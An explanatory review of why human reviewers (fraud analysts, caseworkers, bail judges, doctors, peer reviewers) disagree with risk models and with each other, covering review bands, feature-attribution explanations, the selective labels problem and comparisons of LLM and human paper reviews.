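# Disagreement between human reviewers and AI models, and whether showing scores or explanations reduces it

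## What does a decision look like when a model advises the reviewer?

In many organisations, a statistical model trained on past cases uses the facts of a new case to compute a score, and a person with the authority to act then decides. Online shops screen payments this way. Some child protection agencies use scores when they choose which reports to investigate, some judges see them at bail hearings, and some radiologists see them next to scans. "Reviewer" here means any of these people. Reviewers often disagree with the model, and they often disagree with each other even when they see the same case and score. Researchers have studied why they disagree, who tends to be right, and whether showing reviewers the score or an explanation of it brings their decisions closer together.

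*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online retailer screens payments for fraud. A random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, scores every payment's fraud risk from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves payments that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). A fraud analyst reviews payments with scores in between, called the review band, along with some outside the band that the retailer's own rules flag.

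The analyst opens a page showing the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device type, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can then approve the payment, reject it, or escalate it. Approving it brings in the sale if the customer is honest but loses the goods if not. Rejecting it stops a possible thief but may turn away a good customer. Escalating it passes the payment to a senior colleague, who does more research or contacts the customer. Escalation is more likely to lead to the right decision, but Amarasinghe and colleagues count it as ten extra minutes.

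An override is a decision that goes against what the score implies. The term is harder to apply inside a review band, because the retailer's system attaches no verdict to a score of 560. Counting overrides there requires choosing a cut-off within the band and deciding whether an escalation counts as agreement, disagreement or neither. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on a similar workflow, recommends that organisations fix the permitted actions (confirm, correct, abstain or escalate) and the rules for escalating in advance.

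### Where the review band comes from

The cut-offs, or thresholds, depend on what mistakes cost and on how many cases people have time to read. Suppose for a moment that there are no reviewers and the system must approve or reject everything. It should reject a payment once the probability of fraud passes a threshold that Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, give as

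threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a missed fraud + cost of a false alarm).

The threshold for rejecting a payment is 50% if both mistakes cost the same, but they rarely do. Amarasinghe and colleagues put the cost of a missed fraud at three times the value of the payment. When the retailer blocks an honest payment, they assume a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times the payment, for an expected cost of 0.8 times the payment. The threshold is then 0.8 ÷ 3.8, or about 21%. On those figures, an analyst is right to reject a payment with a 30% chance of fraud, even though the customer is probably honest.

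Adding reviewers turns the single threshold into two. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) work out which cases a team with limited time should read, assuming the reviewer is always right. Let *p* be the probability of fraud. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the chance that a review prevents a mistake is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller, because that is how often the better automatic decision is wrong. At *p* = 0.95 a review prevents a mistake one time in twenty, and at *p* = 0.5 one time in two. So the team should start with the cases nearest 0.5 and work outwards until its time runs out. If the costs differ, the same reasoning shows that reviews are most valuable at the cost threshold, which is around 21% for the retailer. About 15% of the payments in its review band were fraudulent, so the band is in roughly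 the right place.

That 15% also shows that a score of 550 out of 1000 does not mean a 55% chance of fraud. A score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 95% of cases with a score of 0.95 turn out positive.

Singh and colleagues account for both reviewers' pay and their mistakes, and derive a break-even price for each review. This price is the money saved on automatic errors by handing over uncertain cases, divided by the share of cases handed over. If a review costs more than this, the organisation does better with a single threshold and no reviewers. Reviewers' own errors lower the break-even price. The number of staff is a separate limit, which *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* treats as a hard cap on the share of cases that can go to review.

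The width of the band is therefore partly a business decision, and it can change greatly. According to PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026), a trade-press account, the gift card exchange Raise cut the share of orders it reviewed by hand from as many as 18% to 0.25% after adopting custom models from the fraud-software firm Sardine. Its rate of disputed charges also fell, from 0.53% to 0.29%, so better scores presumably explain part of the drop in manual review.

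### Why reviewers see the hard cases

In 1970, Chow and Hellman each studied models that can decline to decide, an ability now called a reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. A case is ambiguous when honest and fraudulent payments look alike on the features the model has. More training data may not help, because the record may lack the fact that would tell them apart, but a reviewer who can phone the customer may be able to get it. A case is novel when it resembles nothing in the training data. A middling score is a reasonable sign of ambiguity but a poor sign of novelty, because a model can give an extreme score to a payment unlike any in its training data. The system will then approve or reject the payment without human review.

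Some teams use a one-sided version of the band. In the alert-review setup of *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), a model flags cases, people review only those cases, and everything else passes without human review.

Either way, reviewers know the model mainly from a selected set of cases. At the retailer, these are the cases where its score is least useful. A model that is right about nearly every payment in the shop can seem no better than chance to the analysts, who never see the easy 85%. Because of this selection, a disagreement rate from a review band is not comparable with one from a hospital where radiologists read every scan.

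### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer can have the case data alone, the data plus the score, or the data plus the score and an explanation. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, compared these three levels of information in a fraud experiment, and Amarasinghe and colleagues later ran a larger one with the same analysts. A study that never tests the score without an explanation cannot separate the effects of the two. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment with five anaesthetists for this, because it compared doctors working unaided with doctors who had both a risk prediction and its explanation. The doctors did better with the system, but the design cannot show whether the explanation contributed anything.

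The explanations in both fraud experiments were feature attributions. A feature is one input to the model, such as the time since the card's last purchase, and its attribution is how much it raised or lowered a particular fraud score. The analysts saw the six features with the largest attributions, out of 111, described in plain language and marked red if they raised the score or green if they lowered it.

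Such a list explains only the score. If the model gives an honest customer 610, the method will produce six contributions to that score, just as it would for a thief.

### How the explanations are made

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining a model's prediction without access to the model's inner workings. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs each one through the model, and records how the output changes. It fits a simple weighted sum to those results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

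LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second run on the same case can give a different list. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty. Jesus and colleagues dealt with it by fixing the random seed and using 5,000 copies.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts with the model's average output, before any features of the case are known, then reveals the features one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. The order usually matters, so SHAP averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. These contributions add up exactly to the difference between the average output and the output for this case.

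*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example in which a decision tree puts a patient's risk at 80 if the patient has both fever and cough, and at 0 otherwise. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20, leaving 60 points to divide between the symptoms when a patient has both. If the fever is revealed first, the expected risk rises from 20 to 40, and the cough then raises it to 80, so the fever gets 20 points and the cough 40. Revealing the cough first swaps these numbers, so each symptom gets 30 points when the two orders are averaged. Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people to divide the points, and the most common answer was an equal split.

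TreeInterpreter, a method by Ando Saabas that works only on tree models, uses a single order of features. It follows the case's path down the tree and credits each change in the expected output to the feature at that fork. If the tree splits on fever first, fever gets 20 and cough gets 40, although both symptoms affect the prediction in the same way. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) finds the same bias in larger trees of this kind, where forks near the root get much less credit than those near the leaves.

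The order of a tree's splits can lower a feature's credit when the feature starts to matter more. Lundberg and colleagues change the tree so that a cough adds an extra 10 points of risk with or without fever. Cough now matters more, so the tree splits on it first. SHAP raises cough's credit from 30 to 35, but TreeInterpreter lowers it from 40 to 25.

Because of these differences, two analysts looking at the same payment and the same score could easily be shown different reasons. Jesus and colleagues applied all three methods to the retailer's payments, using a version of SHAP for trees. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their six features. LIME shared 41% with SHAP and only 23.5% with TreeInterpreter, which is one or two features out of six.

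### Agreement with whom?

"Agreement" can mean that a reviewer's decision matches the model's (human-model agreement) or that different reviewers decide the same case the same way (inter-rater agreement). Both differ from correctness, which means matching the outcome or expert verdict that a study uses as its reference standard. The invented example below has three reviewers, one model and five payments. The model column shows which way the score leans.

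| Payment | Truth | Model | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | honest | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | fraud | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 3 | honest | reject | approve | approve | approve |
| 4 | honest | approve | reject | reject | reject |
| 5 | honest | reject | reject | approve | approve |

The reviewers make 15 decisions, of which seven match the model's and eight are correct. Comparing the reviewers in pairs also gives 15 comparisons, and the two reviewers agree in 13 of them. A manager who looked only at that agreement would think the team was doing very well, yet almost half its decisions are wrong. On payment 2, all three reviewers make the same mistake as the model, and comparing the four decisions with each other would not reveal this shared error.

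The reviewers disagree only on payment 5. If B and C defer to the model and reject the payment, the reviewers agree on everything, matches with the model rise from seven to nine, and correct decisions fall from eight to six. If A adopts B and C's decision instead, the reviewers also agree on everything, but matches with the model fall from seven to six and correct decisions rise from eight to nine.

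People who build these systems commonly expect reviewers to agree more when the model gives them more information. Jesus and colleagues tested whether analysts would agree more on the same transactions when they saw the score, and more when they saw explanations. They gave all the analysts a shared subset of payments at each level of information and measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

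It is reasonable to expect reviewers who see the same score to agree more often, since they have more evidence in common, but this assumes that they interpret the evidence in the same way. A score of 560 may reassure one analyst and worry another. And if only one of them trusts the model, the score will sway only that analyst, so two people who would have agreed on the data alone may end up disagreeing.

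## Why do reviewers and models disagree?

A reviewer and a model can disagree about what will happen, or they can agree about that and still point to different decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, separate prediction from decision in their review of research on judges and risk scores. The model computes its prediction from recorded facts, *X*, such as age, charges and criminal record. The judge sees *X* too, along with facts that the record leaves out, *U* (for unobserved), and irrelevant cues, *ε*, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's own fatigue:

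model's prediction = *f*(*X*)

judge's prediction = *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*)

The predictions can differ because of *U* or *ε*, or because *f* and *g* weigh the same facts differently. The judge then makes a decision, which may also serve aims that have little to do with prediction, such as punishment.

### Facts the model never sees

An emergency doctor can examine the patient, but a model has only what someone entered in a database. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) estimated how much a form can leave out, using records of 2,000 child protection cases in Washington state. Caseworkers had rated each family on a standard risk form and written free-text notes, which earlier researchers had converted into numerical codes. Among cases whose notes described an unsafe home, 31.5% had no such risk recorded on the form. For economic hardship, the figure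 was 27.2%. Some of these gaps may exist because the family's situation changed between the form and the notes. But an algorithm that uses only the form's data will miss whatever the caseworker put only in the notes.

Facts that the model lacks can improve a reviewer's decisions or make them worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues (2025), in which some judges did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose files showed aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a poor guide to misconduct.

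### A test for private information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, test whether experts know something useful that a model's inputs leave out. They group cases with identical inputs. Any model that uses only those inputs must give every case in a group the same score. If the expert's decisions still predict outcomes within the group, the expert is using information that the inputs do not contain.

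Suppose ten patients have identical records and four of them are seriously ill. A model that sees only those records can do no better than give all ten a risk of 40%. If a doctor admits five of them at random, the five will include two of the ill patients on average, and the covariance between admission and illness will average zero. If the five include all four ill patients, the covariance is 0.4 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2. Alur and colleagues prove that predictions based on the expert's decisions then have a lower mean squared error than any such model. The difference is at least four times the square of the covariance, or 0.16 here. In this example the error falls from 0.24, when every patient gets 40%, to 0.08, when admitted patients get 80% and the others get zero.

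The real data cover 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors must either admit each patient or send them home. A standard aid for this decision is the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a number from 0 to 23 computed from nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted. Guidelines allow patients who score 0 or 1 to go home. Alur and colleagues treated each admission as a prediction of an adverse outcome: urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home.

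The 2,893 patients in the main sample fell into 669 groups whose members matched on all nine inputs, and most groups had only a handful of patients. The doctors' decisions seemed to track outcomes within groups, but with so many small groups, some will show that pattern by chance. Grouping patients by Glasgow-Blatchford Score alone gave larger groups, and at most scores the doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes. This shows that doctors add information to this particular score, but a better model might get the same information from the same nine inputs.

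Alur and colleagues' solution is to choose a whole family of models and look for groups of patients that no model in the family can usefully split. They call a group α-indistinguishable if, within it, every model *f* in the family satisfies

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ α,

where *Y* is the outcome and α is a small number. For decision trees with at most three levels of forks, this approach sorted the patients into just seven groups. Among 724 patients held back for testing, the doctors' decisions still correlated with outcomes within these groups, most clearly in one of them.

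So the doctors knew something that no small tree could extract from the nine facts. It may have been something they saw at the bedside, or a pattern in the nine facts too complex for a small tree. Admission itself may also affect the outcome, because only admitted patients can get urgent treatment in hospital. A specialist usually decided on that treatment separately from the emergency doctor, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On average, adding the doctors' decisions improved predictions only slightly, lowering the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that chance could explain.

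### Different aims

The same doctors admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% had an adverse outcome. If admitting a patient counts as predicting an adverse outcome and sending one home counts as predicting none, the doctors were right 55% of the time. A rule of admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who had adverse outcomes, while the doctors sent home about 1% of them.

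Those doctors may forecast accurately but fear a missed bleed much more than an unnecessary admission. If a missed bleed is 19 times as bad, the threshold formula used for fraud gives a cut-off of 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. A doctor is then right to admit a patient with a 10% risk, and may still agree with a model that labels the patient low-risk.

Reviewers may also judge risk over a different period from the one the model predicts. A child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model that predicts whether a child will be referred again or removed from home. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that these are long-term risks, while hotline workers may focus on imminent danger. Saxena and colleagues describe the same mismatch in Washington. In their example, a child was sexually abused but the main carer has since acted to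 protect the child, so the form shows high risk while the notes show no continuing danger.

A high risk also does not mean that acting will help. A family may be very likely to be referred again but already be getting all the help an agency can offer, so an investigation would add little. The caseworker has to judge how much an investigation would help, which a risk score does not measure.

### Outcomes that stand in for other outcomes

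A model learns to predict the outcome recorded in its training data, and that outcome may only be a proxy for the one that matters. Courts care about crime, but their data record re-arrests and convictions. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, many crimes go unreported, and the number that police record depends partly on police resources. So a judge who expects a defendant to offend and a model that predicts no re-arrest can both be right.

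In child protection, the data can include the reviewers' own opinions. When Saxena and colleagues fitted a model to the Washington forms, one of the strongest predictors of overall risk was the caseworker's rating of how well the parent cooperated with the agency. A parent who resents the caseworker may therefore get a higher score. The caseworker and the model will then agree, but their agreement is weak evidence that the child is in danger, because the model uses the caseworker's impression as an input.

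### Strict and lenient reviewers

Two reviewers who agree on the risk can still set different thresholds for acting on it. If one analyst rejects payments above a 20% chance of fraud and another rejects those above 40%, they disagree about every payment in between and no others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that political differences between judges can work this way. A strict judge would rather jail someone harmless than release someone who reoffends, and a lenient judge has the opposite preference.

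Cheng and Chouldechova measured differences of this kind at the Allegheny hotline. They analysed 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019, leaving out those where staff had no discretion. For each referral, one of 76 screeners saw a score from 1 to 20 and recommended whether to investigate. The agency investigated 42% of the referrals. Eleven of the screeners were seniors, who had each handled at least 300 referrals before the model was introduced in August 2016 and at least 300 after. Sixteen were juniors, who had started after the model was introduced and had each handled at least 300. The researchers classed the other 49 as temporary staff.

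All three groups received referrals with almost the same average score, between 13.0 and 13.3, yet the seniors chose to investigate more often at every score. Cheng and Chouldechova fitted a regression that predicts the decision from the score and the type of screener, and lets the effect of the score differ between types. It controls for the month, the supervisor and recorded details such as the alleged abuse and the children's ages. In this regression, juniors were 9.6 percentage points less likely than seniors to investigate at a score of 1, 5.9 percentage points less likely at 13, and 3.8 percentage points less likely at 20. The gap narrows because the juniors followed the score more closely. Each extra point on the scale raised the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points for juniors and 0.8 for seniors.

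The gap at a score of 13 is 12 points without any controls, and it shrinks after controlling for the month and the supervisor. The remaining gap could exist because experience makes screeners more cautious, or because senior screeners get harder referrals. Some supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good data on later maltreatment, so they could not tell which group made better decisions.

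### Inconsistent reviewers

In a bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the extra defendants whom stricter judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If judges differed only in strictness, stricter judges would have jailed everyone whom lenient judges jailed, plus the next most dangerous defendants. Judges in the study also released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk.

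Private information could explain part of the disagreement. But Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Such a model weighs the recorded facts as the judges usually do and leaves out whatever else varies from case to case. If that variation had mostly reflected useful private information, leaving it out should have made the decisions worse.

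Some of the variation seems to come from the order of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which asylum and immigration judges were less likely to decide a case one way if they had decided the previous case the same way. A judge influenced by case order will disagree with colleagues and with the model, and might decide the same case differently on another day.

### The model's own mistakes

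Reviewers and models sometimes disagree because the model is wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that six risk tools for pretrial decisions had AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to reoffend or miss court has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks three in ten such pairs in the wrong order.

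Faulty data cause other errors. Until February 2019, a glitch at the Allegheny hotline often set inputs to zero when the true count was higher. This made many scores too low, though screeners partly compensated. Even without faulty data, two equally accurate models can score the same person differently. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, examines whether such differences change the decision about an applicant.

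### How often would two people disagree?

To interpret how often reviewers disagree with a model, a manager also needs to know how often they disagree with each other. If both rates are 30%, the model disagrees with reviewers no more than a colleague would. Many workplaces cannot make this comparison because only one person decides each case. In scientific peer review, several people assess the same paper, and researchers have compared their reviews with those of large language models (LLMs).

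Human reviewers often disagree with each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Kim and colleagues compared human and LLM reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, one criticism at a time. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of 7,083 submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 papers from the two conferences, and *Style over Substance?* (2026) covered 504 ICLR submissions.

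| Study | Measure | Human and human | Human and LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qin and colleagues | average gap in overall rating, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| Żurawicki and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha, ICLR | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.36 |
| Żurawicki and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha, NeurIPS | 0.24 | 0.12 to 0.26 |
| *Style over Substance?* | closeness to the other reviewers' average, where 1 is identical | 0.835 | 0.791 to 0.882 |
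| Kim and colleagues | share of one person's criticisms that a second reviewer also makes | 25.8% | 27.1% |

Krippendorff's alpha is a relative of kappa that suits ordered ratings, and again 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

In Qin and colleagues' comparison, overall ratings from the LLM DeepSeek-V3.2 were 1.31 times as far from a human reviewer's as two human reviewers' ratings were from each other. The ratio was also 1.31 for ratings of a paper's contribution, but 1.11 for soundness and 1.00 for presentation. Much of the gap in overall ratings came from leniency, since DeepSeek's averaged 1.46 points above the human ones. Qin and colleagues then gave DeepSeek the guidance for area chairs, the senior academics who oversee reviewers, which includes choosing the lower rating when undecided. This made DeepSeek stricter and reduced the difference to 0.20 points, but the correlation between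 its ranking of the papers and the human ranking rose only from 0.377 to 0.387.

An LLM can also beat the human baseline without judging papers well. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 and humans scored 0.835 when each was compared with the average of a paper's remaining reviewers. Suppose three people rate a paper 3, 5 and 8. They differ from the average of the other two by 3.5, 0.5 and 4 points, or about 2.7 on average. An LLM that rates every paper 5 without reading it differs from the same averages by 1 point on average. Real LLMs do lean towards the middle. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), which covers 300 ICLR submissions, finds that they use a narrower part of the scale than people do. Sonnet's ratings were still informative, since they predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.71.

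Żurawicki and colleagues found large differences between LLMs. GPT-5 agreed with the human panels about as well as the panels' members agreed with each other, while an older DeepSeek model agreed with them at most half as well. They also had each LLM rate the papers under two prompts. GPT-5's two sets of ratings agreed with an alpha of 0.76 for ICLR and 0.47 for NeurIPS. For the other four LLMs, alpha was near zero or negative, so the wording of the prompt affected their ratings more than the paper did. Some human reviewers now write with the help of LLMs, which may inflate these measures of agreement between people and LLMs.

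Kim and colleagues' results seem to suggest that an LLM could replace one human reviewer with little effect on the range of criticisms, but that replacing all of them would have a larger effect. On a second measure, which compares criticisms in pairs, those from two LLMs overlapped about 21% of the time and those from two people about 3%. Agreement among three LLMs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three people, because the LLMs are more likely to share an error. Scientists who checked the criticisms judged 82% to 86% of the LLMs' to be correct, against 92% for each paper's best human reviewer. However, they judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, against 48% for the best human reviewer.

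### What a score or an explanation could change

Inconsistency is the cause that a shared score seems most likely to reduce, at least among reviewers who give it some weight.

Disagreements caused by differences in strictness should persist even when reviewers see scores or explanations. Suppose a score convinces two analysts that a payment has a 30% chance of being fraudulent. If one rejects payments above 20% and the other only above 40%, they will still reach different decisions. Explaining the score would not help, because they already agree about the evidence. Telling them which threshold to use might help, as the area-chair guidance did for DeepSeek.

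When a reviewer has useful information that the model lacks, decisions would get worse if showing a score removed the disagreement. An explanation could help the reviewer judge how far to depart from the score. For example, if the explanation shows that a patient's racing pulse has already raised the score, the doctor has no reason to raise the estimate again because of it. If the patient is also confused and the model has no data on confusion, the doctor does have a reason to go higher. Explanations could therefore move some decisions towards the model and others away from it. Two reviewers who know different facts may also keep disagreeing until they share them.

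A caseworker may read a score as a measure of danger tonight when it actually predicts removal from home at some later date. A list of influential features will not correct that misunderstanding, but a plain statement of what the model predicts would. Even a caseworker who understands the score may care more about danger tonight, in which case the disagreement will remain.

A score alone gives a reviewer little help in noticing that the model is wrong, but an explanation sometimes could. For example, a screener would catch a mistake if the reasons for a low score included "no earlier referrals" but the file showed five. The explanation would not reveal a faulty input that it didn't list, and it might not reveal an error in what the model learned from its training data.

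## When a reviewer and the model disagree, who is right?

When a judge releases a defendant whom the model rated dangerous, the court later learns whether the defendant came back for trial. If the judge instead jails someone the model rated safe, nobody can learn whether that person would have come back. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome that would test it.

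The same gap appears wherever people accept some cases and reject others. A shop rarely finds out whether a payment it rejected was honest, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives loans and school admissions as further examples. Medicine has a closely related problem, verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only some patients get the definitive test.

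### How missing outcomes mislead

Suppose 100 defendants come to court. The judge releases 80 of them and the algorithm would also release 80, but not the same 80.

| Group | Defendants | Would miss court if released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge and algorithm both release | 70 | 7 |
| Only the judge releases | 10 | 3 |
| Only the algorithm releases | 10 | unknown |
| Neither releases | 10 | unknown |

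Ten of the 80 defendants the judge released miss court, or 12.5%. The algorithm's rate depends on how ten people who spent the period in jail would have behaved if released. One shortcut is to assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of sentencing in Virginia in which Stevenson and Doleac (2024) made this assumption. If the shortcut predicts one missed court date among the ten, the algorithm's rate is 8 in 80, or 10%, and the judge looks worse.

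But perhaps the judge jailed those ten because of something in the file that the score leaves out. If five of them would have missed court, the algorithm's rate is 12 in 80, or 15%, and the judge is better. From the records alone, the algorithm's rate could be anywhere from 7 in 80 to 17 in 80.

A fair comparison also has to hold the release rate constant, as this example does, because a very strict judge may see few missed court dates simply by releasing few defendants.

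### How the bail study fills the gap

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes for the 62 bail judges mentioned earlier, who work in a large mid-Atlantic city. Their data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended jail when the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in about 16% of cases. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, details of the charge and warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

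They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to jail, or 18% overall. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest), so misconduct is a fair measure of their decisions.

Angelova and colleagues calculated the following for each judge:

judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

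Both rates count misconduct only among released defendants. A judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does gets a difference of zero, however strict or lenient the judge is. A positive difference means the judge is worse than the algorithm at telling which defendants are risky.

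Calculating the algorithm's misconduct rate still requires outcomes for people whom judges jailed. To estimate these, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigns defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less at random. Among defendants whose scores fall below some cut-off, one judge might release 75%, another 85% and another 95%, but the rota gives all three similar defendants. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against that judge's release rate, fitted a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off went free. The estimate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They repeated this at other cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate across the range of release rates that the judges chose.

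The estimate depends heavily on that line. If the researchers had ignored the rota and assumed first the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. However, a more cautious method gives almost the same main result. It extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge, then assumes the best and worst about the remaining defendants.

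### What the bail study found

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. A more cautious method put the share at 87% or more. The share was 91% when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, in case judges cared mostly about serious crime. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points at their existing release rates.

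Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released people at random. Random release would give a misconduct rate of about 14.7%, however many people were released, and the actual misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%. The standard error on the 69% is 14 percentage points, so the share is quite uncertain.

The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides. A judge in that group may have been right to override the algorithm many times, but the mistakes outweighed the successes. The study can't show whether a single override was right, because nobody knows what any particular jailed defendant would have done if released.

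The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck doesn't seem to explain the differences between judges. Judges' performance on the earlier half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance on the later half, after allowing for statistical noise.

### What sets the better judges apart

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the 10% with confidence. Angelova and colleagues therefore defined high-skill judges more loosely, as those whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some judges in this group may be slightly worse than the algorithm.

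High-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and they did so for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, sex, race, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict skill. A career in law enforcement was the only background characteristic that did, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. That finding needs confirming elsewhere because there were only 62 judges and many characteristics to test.

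High-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. The researchers trained one model to imitate each group, using only the facts available to the algorithm, and the two models performed almost identically. The high-skill judges did better than their imitation, so whatever else they considered helped them, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

One source of error for low-skill judges was other defendants' cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' release rates hardly changed. Misconduct among released defendants did not fall detectably, so the extra caution seems to have achieved little.

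The groups also set different conditions for release. Low-skill judges were 10 percentage points more likely to require money, although the report didn't include what a defendant could afford. High-skill judges were more likely to order supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

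The low-skill judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's. Their usual ways of weighing the facts in the reports account for only about 1 point of that gap, and the rest looks like inconsistency from case to case.

### Do other courts show the same pattern?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two analyses of another set of bail cases. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) also used differences in leniency between randomly assigned judges to fill in missing outcomes. In their simulations, following an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data with fewer assumptions about what judges want. He found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where judges made those mistakes improved the results, but whether it should decide every case depended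 on how one weighs crime against jailing.

A study of a different tool favoured the judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges chose between cash bail and release on a signature. Judges did not see the tool's recommendation in half of the cases. In that half, their decisions differed from the recommendation 30% of the time, and the tool was harsher in about two-thirds of those disagreements. The researchers could not observe what would have happened had the tool decided alone, so they calculated upper and lower limits for its error rate relative to the judges'. The tool made more mistakes than the judges about who would miss court and who would commit a violent crime, and in particular it recommended cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble.

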